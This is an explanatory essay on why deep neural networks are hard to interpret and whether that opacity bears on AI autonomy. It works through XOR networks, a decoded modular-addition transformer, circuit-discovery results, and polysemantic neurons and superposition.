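# Why deep neural networks are hard to interpret, and what that means for judging whether AI systems are autonomous

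## How a deep network computes, and what "opaque" and "autonomous" mean

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Programmers choose the layout of the arithmetic, and an automatic procedure then sets the numbers in it from examples. Such networks recognise faces, steer cars, play board games and produce the text of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers can print out every number inside them but usually cannot explain why a particular input led to a particular output. People call networks opaque, or black boxes, for this reason, and researchers in the field of interpretability try to make them easier to understand.

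The same opacity comes up in arguments about whether AI systems are autonomous, meaning roughly self-governing. Some people see a choice that no engineer can explain and conclude that the choice was the machine's own. Others think a system becomes more autonomous as people lose control of it, and still others hold that nobody can know what a system is trying to do without looking inside it. The strength of these arguments depends partly on what happens inside a network, whose individual parts are less mysterious than the phrase "black box" suggests. It also depends on what "opaque" and "autonomous" mean, and writers use both words in several ways.

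### Neurons, weights and training

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The output is the neuron's activation on that input. The name comes from a simplified model of the nerve cell that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. *Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2020) points out that modern language processing no longer draws on the biology.

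A common choice for the nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The network needs a nonlinear function because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so without one, a hundred layers could compute only what a single layer can.

A network's neurons are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the raw numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, the output layer holds the answer, and the layers between them are called hidden layers. According to Müller's *Deep opacity in AI* (2025), a network with more than one hidden layer usually counts as deep. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a textbook chapter by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, represents the whole network as a single function, y = f(x; θ), where x is the input, y is the output and θ is all the weights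 and biases. Training searches for a θ that makes f come close to the function the developers want.

The search works by gradient descent. Developers start with random weights, run an example through the network, and compute a number, the loss, that measures how far the output lies from the right answer. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight went up a little. The procedure moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

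new weight = old weight − (step size) × (rate of change of the loss with respect to that weight)

It then does the same with the next batch of examples, and so on, perhaps millions of times. No one specifies how the network should solve the task.

A transformer language model, the kind behind today's chatbots, has the same parts but far more of them. Researchers at Google introduced the design in 2017. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and a block of ordinary neurons then transforms the list further. The model uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the calculation again. Training on a very large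 body of text adjusts the model's billions of weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Developers then train the model further, on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers, until it follows instructions instead of just continuing a text.

### Two networks for "exactly one"

A network with two hidden neurons is small enough to follow by eye, unlike one with billions of weights. Such a network can tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on. This function is called "exclusive or", or XOR, and is the worked example in *Deep Feedforward Networks*. Each input, x1 and x2, is 1 when on and 0 when off. The output should be 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

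A single ReLU neuron with weights w1 and w2 and bias b cannot compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on and 0 otherwise. The bias must be zero or negative for the output to be 0 when both inputs are off. Both w1 + b and w2 + b must equal 1 for the output to be 1 when only one input is on. The sum with both inputs on is then w1 + w2 + b = 2 − b, which is at least 2, but an output of 0 requires a sum of 0 or less.

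Two hidden neurons are enough. Network A computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 − 2·h2

The neuron h1 has a weight of 1 on each input, so its value is the number of inputs that are on. The neuron h2 has the same weights and a bias of −1, which keeps it at zero unless both inputs are on. The output is the value of h1, minus 2 if both inputs are on.

Network B has the same layout and different numbers:

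h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y = h1 + h2

In this network, the neuron h1 is active only when the first input is on and the second is off, h2 is active only in the reverse case, and the output adds the two. No neuron counts how many inputs are on.

| x1 | x2 | A: h1 | A: h2 | A: output | B: h1 | B: h2 | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
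| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Neither network contains the rule "exactly one". Network A consists of six weights and a single non-zero bias, and a reader who met the numbers 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1 and −2 in a file would have to work out what they do together. Gradient descent does not need the rule either. Suppose every number in network A is already right except the last weight, which stands at −1 when it should be −2. On the input (1, 1) the output is then 2 − 1 = 1, where the right answer is 0. If the loss is the squared error, its rate of change with respect to that weight is 2 × (output − target) × h2 = 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. With a step size of 0.1 the weight moves to −1.2 and the output falls to 0.8. Each further step removes a fifth of the remaining error, and after twenty of them the weight is about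 −1.99. (A real training run moves all the weights at once, and rarely ends in whole numbers as clean as these.)

Someone who saw only the four input pairs and their outputs could not tell network A from network B, but the two can give different outputs on pairs nobody tested. If both inputs are 0.5, A gives 1 and B gives 0. If both are 2, A gives −2 and B still gives 0. Correct answers on all four tested pairs don't determine what a network does on others, and a language model can receive far more inputs than anyone can test.

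Opening up a network may not settle how it works, even at this scale. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained a network on this same XOR task and kept it small enough to examine exhaustively. The study listed every possible circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that might perform the computation, and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. It also listed logical formulas that yield the XOR table and looked for places in the network where the steps of each formula might be carried out. Both starting with a circuit and asking what it computed, and starting with a formula and asking where it was, produced counterexamples to the idea that a network has one unique explanation. The formulas above make the method clear enough for A and B, but that is partly because the weights are so tidy.

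### What people mean by "opaque"

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine "thinks"* distinguishes three reasons why a person may not understand an algorithm's decision, such as a bank's rejection of a loan application based on a computer's score. The bank may keep the scoring method secret, to protect its business or to stop applicants from gaming it. The bank may publish the method, but the applicant may lack the training to understand it. Or experts may not understand the method either, because a learning algorithm fits its numbers to the data in a space of very many dimensions, and human reasoning does not work on that scale. Disclosure would solve the problem of secrecy, and a programming course or a hired expert would make up for the applicant's lack of training. These remedies do little about the third problem, structural opacity, which is the one at issue in arguments about autonomy.

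Müller similarly distinguishes "shallow" opacity, where the institution could find out the reasons if it wanted to, from "standard" opacity, where even its analysts cannot find them out. He adds "deep" opacity, which no expert could remove.

These classifications do not define opacity itself. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, an essay on the history of the idea, criticizes Burrell for this and treats structural opacity as a variant of a notion from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) defines a process as epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, every "epistemically relevant" element of the process, meaning every element that bears on whether to trust the result. The process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know all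 of these elements. What counts as relevant varies. For example, one mathematician may need to see a step of a proof that another finds too trivial to write down.

On this account, whether a process is opaque depends on who is trying to understand it and when. A network may be opaque to its users but not to its developers, or opaque today but clear in ten years. A single relevant element that X does not know is enough to make the process opaque to X. Humphreys had computer simulations in mind, where scientists write the equations and lose track only because the machine carries out too many steps too fast. A trained network is harder still to understand because nobody wrote its equations with a meaning in mind.

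Müller traces the worry to the practice of giving reasons. People who ask why the bank refused the loan want a justification, and even a complete list of causes may not contain one. A March 2026 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber treats opacity as less worrying and largely practical, depending on how much effort it takes to follow the steps in time for a decision and whether the result is worth that effort. The post adds that human minds are often opaque in Humphreys's sense, to each other and to themselves.

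### Where the opacity comes from

The philosopher Anders Søgaard asks which property of deep networks makes them opaque, and distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts cannot say, on inspection, why it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque when they cannot say, on inspection, how the training data led to its weights. Similarly, a doctor might explain a diagnosis by pointing to the case at hand ("this patch on the scan looks like a tumour") or to experience with earlier patients ("your symptoms match theirs").

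Other writers had blamed five properties of networks for their opacity. Networks are large and nonlinear, and they work with continuous quantities where a person might prefer yes-or-no categories. They are "instrumental", in that they rely on internal quantities to which nobody has assigned a meaning. Their training is also incremental. It adjusts the weights one batch of examples at a time, so the order of the examples can affect the result.

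To test a property, Søgaard adds it to a model that everyone agrees is transparent and asks whether the model becomes opaque. He uses small decision trees, which are nested if-then rules, and small Naive Bayes classifiers, which combine probabilities that a person could work out by counting. One of his trees sorts coloured shapes, giving 1 for a red cylinder or a blue box and 0 for a red box or a blue cylinder. This is the "exactly one" function again, with "red" and "box" as the two inputs, but here a person can read the rule directly from the tree.

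| Property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? | Søgaard's ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No | Nobody can take in a tree with a million nested rules, but a single probability in a huge Naive Bayes model is still easy to compute from the data |
| Continuity | No | No | Small Naive Bayes models are continuous and transparent |
| Nonlinearity | No | No | Small decision trees are nonlinear and transparent; a ReLU works like a simple tax threshold |
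| Instrumentality | No | No | Physicists use mass as shorthand for volume times density without confusion |
| Incrementality | No | Yes, unless the method reaches the same result in any order | Even a two-weight network depends on a sequence of examples that nobody has kept |

A network is hard to read because it is big, and its training history is hard to reconstruct because it learned in small steps whose order mattered. By this standard, networks A and B are not inference-opaque, but a trained version of either would still be training-opaque.

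The difficulty may come from the combination of size with other properties. Søgaard grants that a large model is more complex when every part depends on every other, but he points out that other learning methods are also large, instrumental and incremental, and that people often regard some of them, such as random forests (collections of many decision trees), as transparent. He also reports finding no published example of a small model that is inference-opaque. This is decent evidence that size matters most, but he does not claim to have proved that it is the only source of opacity, and the test cannot show that, because it adds one property at a time. Size could also make a network hard to interpret either because there are so many neurons or because each neuron takes part in many unrelated jobs, as the superposition hypothesis holds.

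If networks are hard to interpret because of their size, the remedy is a shorter description, which leaves things out. Søgaard compares this to summarising a long novel on one page and then on half a page. Some methods can delete 95% of a network's weights with little loss of performance, but a network of a million weights would still have 50,000 left.

He also doubts that people are any less opaque. Suppose all the sleep apnoea patients a doctor has seen happened to have bushy eyebrows, and the doctor now diagnoses the condition in another man with bushy eyebrows. Nobody can check whether the eyebrows influenced the diagnosis, and the doctor may not know either, whereas every step of a network's calculation can be printed out. If he is right, opacity alone cannot distinguish machines from people, or autonomous systems from non-autonomous ones.

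### What people mean by "autonomous"

In *Autonomy*, a chapter in a handbook of AI ethics, Wheeler starts from the idea that an autonomous thing governs itself, and that for machines governing means control. This leads to two senses of autonomy. A system has operational autonomy, the milder sense, when people have given it a significant degree of control over some task. Examples are a self-driving car and a weapon that selects and attacks targets once a soldier has switched it on. A system has full autonomy, the more demanding sense, when it arrives at its own plan of life and revises it in the light of experience and evidence. People have full autonomy in mind when they imagine a superintelligence whose aims diverge from humanity's.

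Wheeler follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that an agent can be in control of its actions without controlling all the forces that act on it. Wheeler's example is a footballer who allows for the wind and scores from a free kick. Wheeler also accepts that the demanding sense of autonomy is not fully clear, because saying that a plan is the agent's own requires some account of the self, and perhaps of consciousness.

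Wheeler draws on Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, for what lies between the two senses. Boden's *Autonomy and Artificiality* (1993) starts from a conflict of intuitions. An ant that only reacts to each pebble in its path seems to lack autonomy because its surroundings determine what it does. But a robot that carries out a plan its programmer installed seems no more autonomous, because the programmer decided what it does. Boden resolves this by treating autonomy as a matter of degree along three dimensions.

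One dimension of autonomy is how far experience has shaped the agent's inner mechanisms, so that its response depends on its past as well as its current situation. Another is how far those mechanisms arose from within rather than being imposed by somebody. Boden illustrates this with a computer model of flocking birds in which each bird follows three rules about its near neighbours: keep a minimum distance, match their speed and direction, and move towards their centre. The flock parts around an obstacle and rejoins on the far side, although none of the rules is about the flock as a whole. The third dimension is how far the agent can reflect on its own mechanisms and change them, as people do when they deliberate.

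A trained network does fairly well on the first of these, if training counts as experience. The second is harder to judge, because if training produced network A's counting method, nobody installed it, but somebody did choose the examples and the loss. Most networks do badly on the third because their weights stay fixed once they are in use, though a language model that rereads and corrects its own written reasoning does something a little like what the third requires. Wheeler thinks even the upper end of Boden's account falls short of full autonomy, because the account has no proper place for an agent that forms and revises its own plan of life.

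Law and engineering use less demanding definitions of autonomy. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines an AI system as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which its preamble explains as some independence from human involvement and some ability to operate without human intervention. The Act does not specify the levels. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and sets out levels adapted from a scale that engineers devised for self-driving cars. At A.0, the lowest level, the system can act only as its principal (the person or group in charge) dictates. At A.3, it does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions, and at A.5, the highest, it does everything without oversight.

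Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the top level of this scale, A.5, "full autonomy". The label can mislead, because a system at that level might pursue a goal that somebody else gave it, indefinitely and unsupervised. In Wheeler's terms, that is the greatest extent of operational autonomy. They place the ability to generate goals on a separate scale, for goal complexity, and only at its highest level. Under their scheme, a system could therefore be wholly unsupervised without having goals of its own, or form its own goals under close supervision.

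None of these definitions includes opacity. The AI Act requires transparency from the makers of high-risk systems, but does not treat it as part of autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect seven definitions of an AI agent from computer science, and the closest any of them comes to including opacity is a phrase about behaviour that nobody specified in advance. People could still fully understand such behaviour. Wheeler does discuss opacity, but as a reason to be nervous about handing over control, since a network may sort the world into categories other than ours.

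Boden comes closest to the subject when she distinguishes emergence that people can understand from emergence that they cannot. The flock is the first kind, because anyone who knows the three rules can see why it holds together. Her example of the second kind is a program by the artist Karl Sims that breeds pictures by randomly changing short pieces of code. Sims could look up the code behind any picture on the screen but often could not explain why it produced that picture. Boden also notes that people tend to associate autonomy with unpredictability, and that a fully deterministic process can be unpredictable too. But she does not use unintelligibility or unpredictability as a criterion for autonomy. On her account, an agent is more autonomous if it made its own mechanisms, whether or not anyone can understand them.

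### Three arguments from opacity to autonomy

The definitions do not link opacity to autonomy, so anyone who infers that a system is autonomous because it is opaque needs a further argument. People make three such arguments.

The origin argument is that if nobody can explain an output from what people put into the system, such as its code, training data and instructions, then those people are not the output's real source, and the output is the system's own.

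According to the control argument, people do not control a system if they cannot foresee what it will do or cannot correct it when it goes wrong. The system is autonomous to that extent, whatever its makers intended.

The evidence argument is that nobody can know whether a system has goals of its own while its internal workings are opaque. The answer depends on those workings, and very different workings can produce the same behaviour.

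## A small network decoded completely: addition modulo 113

Researchers have worked out in detail how a few trained networks get their answers. One of the most closely studied is a small transformer that does addition modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours. If the total is 113 or more, you subtract 113, so 60 plus 80 gives 27 instead of 140. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network and then worked out its method from its weights.

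The network has a single layer with 512 neurons. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 61 comes after 60. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing.

The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, as if it had memorised a table. After about 10,000 rounds of training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of late jump "grokking". The networks never made the jump without weight decay or something similar. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so that large weights last only where they reduce the loss.

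### Addition by rotation

The numbers 0 to 112 can be placed at equal distances around a circle, about 3.2 degrees apart. The number 60 is then at 191 degrees and 80 is at 255. The two angles add up to 446 degrees, which is one full turn plus 86 degrees, the position of 27. Dropping the full turn is equivalent to subtracting 113 from 140, the ordinary sum of 60 and 80.

The network does something close to this, but on five circles at once. Each circle has a frequency k, and consecutive numbers on it are k of the 3.2-degree steps apart. In the network the researchers studied most closely, the five frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The angle between consecutive numbers, 2πk/113 radians, is written w below. The method on each circle is as follows.

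1. The network converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on the circle, and does the same for b.
2. The attention operation and the neurons combine these into the coordinates of the sum, in line with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. The output weights give every candidate answer c, from 0 to 112, a score:

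cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

4. The network adds up each candidate's scores from the five circles, and the highest total wins.

The third step needs only a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the weights can store.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. For a = 60, b = 80 and c = 27, a + b − c is 113, which is k full turns on every circle. No other candidate scores 1 on any circle, though some come close. The table compares 27 with two wrong answers, assuming for simplicity that all five circles count equally.

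| Candidate c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **5** |
| 28 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | **−1.97** |
| 35 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | **1.40** |

With only the first circle, 35 would score almost as well as the right answer. The other circles rule it out.

### Testing the account

Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways. They looked for waves in the weights that convert numbers into coordinates, and found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any appreciable size. The rest of the network made significant use of only five. They also compared the formula with the network's actual scores, 113 for each of the 12,769 pairs, or about 1.4 million in all. With one adjustable coefficient per circle, the formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the scores.

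The stronger tests changed the network and measured the loss again. For comparison, giving all 113 answers equal probability produces a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas in sines and cosines | 0.00000025 |
| Remove everything from the scores except the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the parts of the neurons' activations that the output weights read as sines and cosines at those frequencies | 0.00000012 |
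| Remove those parts and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, and removing all the others slightly improved its performance. This is good evidence that the network relies on the rotation method, because a description that only happened to match the outputs would give no reason to expect either result.

The researchers then applied similar measurements to earlier stages of training. The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 rounds. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the rotation method, while its test results hardly changed. Test performance jumped only after that, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. The network therefore changed gradually inside even though its performance changed suddenly, but the researchers still could not predict when the jump would come.

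*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the case to illustrate that this kind of research can reveal how a network learns an algorithm as well as which algorithm it has learned. In Søgaard's terms, the work reduces both training-opacity and inference-opacity. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) later studied a simpler network on the same task and traced its final frequencies to its random starting weights.

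The decoding was not quite complete, however. The identities in the second step require multiplication, and ReLU neurons do not multiply. Nanda and colleagues showed what went into the neurons and what came out, but not how the neurons turned one into the other. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained this step for a closely related kind of network. On their account, each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. Together the rectangles approximate an integral whose exact value is proportional to the score cos(w(a + b − c)). In their main example, the approximation was off by 3 to 5%. From the weights alone, without running every input, they could guarantee only a much looser error limit of 48 to 70%. They attributed the gap to their incomplete understanding of how the rectangles fit together.

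### The Clock and the Pizza

Another network trained on the same task may use a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. They found the rotation method, which they called the Clock, in networks with ordinary attention. In other networks, they fixed the attention to treat all tokens alike, so the neurons did most of the computation. These networks seemed to use a different method, which the researchers called the Pizza.

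The Pizza method also places the numbers on circles, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint falls inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can get the answer from the slice that contains the midpoint. The two methods score a candidate differently:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
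Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is close to zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because the midpoint is then near the centre, where all the slices meet. Suppose a network used the Pizza method modulo 113 with the five frequencies above. On the circle with k = 14, the numbers 60 and 80 are 172 degrees apart, and the factor is only 0.07. On the circle with k = 35 it is 0.82, so the network could still use that circle to identify the correct answer, 27.

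Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in their fixed-attention network. With only one of its circles left, it got 33% of the sums right and failed on pairs at particular distances from each other. With three circles, it got 91% right. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the one-circle scores, against 75% for the Clock formula. Turning attention up gradually moved networks from the Pizza to the Clock. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

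Researchers now dispute whether the Clock and the Pizza are really two methods. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues studied all the neurons of one frequency as a group, in hundreds of trained networks, including the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both kinds, the inputs to the neurons formed the same disc, the shape that comes from adding two points on a circle. They conclude that the Clock, as originally described, does not occur in practice. Their proof assumes that the input to each first-layer neuron is one wave in a plus one wave in b, a pattern reported in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). Yip and colleagues had already found that the final scores of a supposed Pizza network fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza one,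 because weaker waves at twice the main frequencies make up for the Pizza's bad pairs.

This is partly a disagreement about how much two calculations must share to count as the same algorithm. Both sides can inspect the same weights, and both find the numbers arranged on circles. The general idea also seems fairly robust, since *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric products in a network that takes pictures of two numbers and generates a picture of their sum.

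### Several explanations of one network

A single network can also have several explanations that all pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues counted an explanation of an XOR network as valid if it reproduced the network's outputs without error or if its steps matched the effects of changing the network's activations. Many incompatible explanations met these standards, and the number grew quickly with the size of the network. A stricter standard might exclude some of them, and toy networks might be unusual.

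This problem also seems to occur in larger networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, several circuits with little overlap can produce the same behaviour. A large network contains so many possible circuits that some will give nearly identical results by chance, and the small differences between them do not change the network's answer if it scores well above the alternatives. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different circuits with the same function in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

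How much this matters in practice is less clear. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models and found that alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, but less common when it was high. It also found that two standard ways of disabling a neuron, setting its activation to zero and substituting its activation from another input, gave completely different results for which neurons mattered. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which examines circuits submitted as formal evidence, found that its alternative circuits were not interchangeable, so the choice between them could affect what an auditor concludes.

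One response is to require circuits to be stable. The circuit researchers find can change substantially when they swap their examples for others with the same meaning. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a way to guarantee that a circuit will stay the same under small changes of this kind. This guarantee makes an explanation more reliable, but it doesn't rule out other explanations.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

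Nanda and colleagues found their explanation largely by hand, and they note that larger networks would need automated methods. A program cannot try every subset of 512 neurons, because there are about 10^154 of them, so it would need a shortcut.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that many searches for circuits are unlikely to have a good general shortcut. In one such search, the task is to find a circuit, within a given size limit, that by itself gives the same output as the network on one input. This problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network, and most computer scientists think there is none. The problem remains hard even if the number of layers is limited, or if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest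 possible size. It is harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input.

These worst-case results show that no efficient method is likely to work for every network. They apply to networks made only of ordinary neurons, which transformers contain as components. A particular trained network may have regularities that make it easier to read, as the addition network did. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it as a general rule. They also prove that a program can do some more modest searches quickly, such as finding a circuit that reproduces the output on one input and one neuron that the circuit needs, if the circuit may include unnecessary neurons.

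The addition network was also easier to interpret because the researchers knew the right answer to every problem and could test a proposed explanation on all 12,769 inputs. Testing every possible input is impossible with a language model.

### Unprogrammed but explained

The network learned the rotation method, which is based on sines and cosines, during training. Nanda and colleagues chose the network's layout, the examples, the loss and the weight decay, but they did not specify the method. Even so, people can now explain why the network answers 27 when given 60 and 80, and can identify which parts they would have to remove to make it fail. A method that nobody programmed is therefore not necessarily opaque, and some programmed processes are opaque, such as Humphreys's computer simulations.

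The difference matters for the origin argument, which treats an unexplained output as the machine's own. Decoding the network did not change its weights. Yet if its method had been its own only because nobody could explain it, the method would have stopped being the network's own once researchers explained it.

The fact that nobody programmed the method is a better candidate, because it concerns the network's history and stays true however much people learn about how the network works. It also fits Boden's idea that an agent is more autonomous if its mechanisms arose from within. But it is not enough for full autonomy, because the addition network has no goals to form or revise.

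## A neuron that responds to cats and cars: many concepts in few units

The addition network had one task, and its researchers could list every possible input. A network that recognises photographs has to represent fur, wheels, water and thousands of other things that nobody has listed. The obvious way to read such a network is to find out what each neuron responds to, one at a time. This worked for many neurons in InceptionV1, a network that Google researchers introduced in 2014 to sort photographs into a thousand categories. It failed for others, including one that responded to both cats and cars.

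### From edges to dog heads

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes findings from thousands of hours of studying InceptionV1's neurons. Each neuron processes one patch of the image at a time. Neurons in the early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and lines, and each later layer combines the patterns from the layer before.

Some fairly early neurons are curve detectors, which respond to arcs with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to curves at a particular angle, and together they cover the full circle. Their weights show how they work, with positive weights on cruder curve detectors from an earlier layer, arranged along the curve, and negative weights on detectors that face the opposite way. The next layer uses the curve detectors to find more complex shapes, including circles and spirals.

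Later layers detect whole objects in a similar way. One neuron detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom. The network detects dog heads with two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway suppresses the other, and later neurons respond to a head facing either way.

Olah and colleagues had good evidence that the curve detectors respond to curves. They generated images that activated these neurons as strongly as possible, and the images contained curves. When they rotated a photograph, one detector's response weakened as the response of its neighbour grew. They also built artificial curve detectors, setting the weights by hand to match their explanation, and these behaved much like the originals. They could not rule out that the neurons also respond, rarely, to something else.

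Some neurons responded to patterns that the researchers had not expected. High-low frequency detectors, for example, respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth colour on the other. This probably helps the network find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. These neurons were still easy to understand once somebody had worked out what they did.

### Why the cat-and-car neuron is a problem

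The neuron called 4e:55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When researchers generated images to activate it, they got cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, which suggests that it isn't just detecting something cats and cars share, such as two round spots side by side. The researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

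Polysemantic neurons make it hard to read a network one unit at a time. You can't tell from 4e:55's activity alone whether the picture contains a cat or a car. A positive weight from 4e:55 to a later neuron is also ambiguous, because it might help recognise cats, help recognise cars, or be a compromise between the two. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them has to serve 25 pairs of meanings. Language models have the same problem. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

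Another part of InceptionV1 suggested an explanation. The car detector with the windows and wheels responds only to cars, but the next layer has no neuron just for cars. The weights spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. Since the network had already separated cars from dogs, Olah and colleagues thought it was mixing them to save space. A later layer could still tell them apart as long as they rarely appeared together. They called this superposition. Cammarata has since rejected this interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026).

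### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied superposition in networks so small that they could choose the features themselves. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "curve" or "French text". Their networks squeeze a list of feature values, x, into a shorter list, h, and then try to recover the original:

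h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The weights W give each feature a direction, a fixed pattern across the numbers in h. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of biases.

Suppose there are three features, A, B and C, and h has room for only two numbers. The directions can point to the corners of a triangle, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)
B = (−0.5, 0.87)
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only A is active, h is (1, 0). To read a feature back, the network multiplies each number in h by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the results. This gives 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. The ReLU replaces the negative numbers with zero, which leaves the right answer. The method fails when two or more features are active at once.

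| Active features | Stored numbers (h) | Readout for A, B, C | After ReLU | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

The network could instead use one number for A, another for B, and none for C. It would then always represent A and B correctly, but make an error whenever C was active. Which option is better depends on how often the features occur. The next table covers the case where each feature is either fully on or off, independently of the others, and the biases are zero.

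| How often each feature is active | Average squared error, storing only A and B | Average squared error, storing all three |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.017 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.00015 |

Sharing is slightly worse when each feature is active half the time, but far better when each is active 1% of the time, because two rare features seldom occur together. Researchers call features that are usually inactive "sparse". Most things that a photograph or sentence could contain are sparse.

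Elhage and colleagues found that training produces such arrangements. They trained networks to store five features of varying importance in two numbers. When all the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are only 72 degrees apart, so an active feature also produces a weak positive reading for its neighbours. The network learned small negative biases that reduced this error. Without the ReLU, it never stored more than two features.

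Larger networks have much more room for this. A layer of n neurons can have at most n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. The small networks also tended to give opposite directions to features that never occurred together, which would fit the idea that cars and dogs can share neurons.

These experiments show that superposition can arise in training and why it would be useful, but not that it explains the cat-and-car neuron. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. Polysemantic neurons can have other causes. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic.

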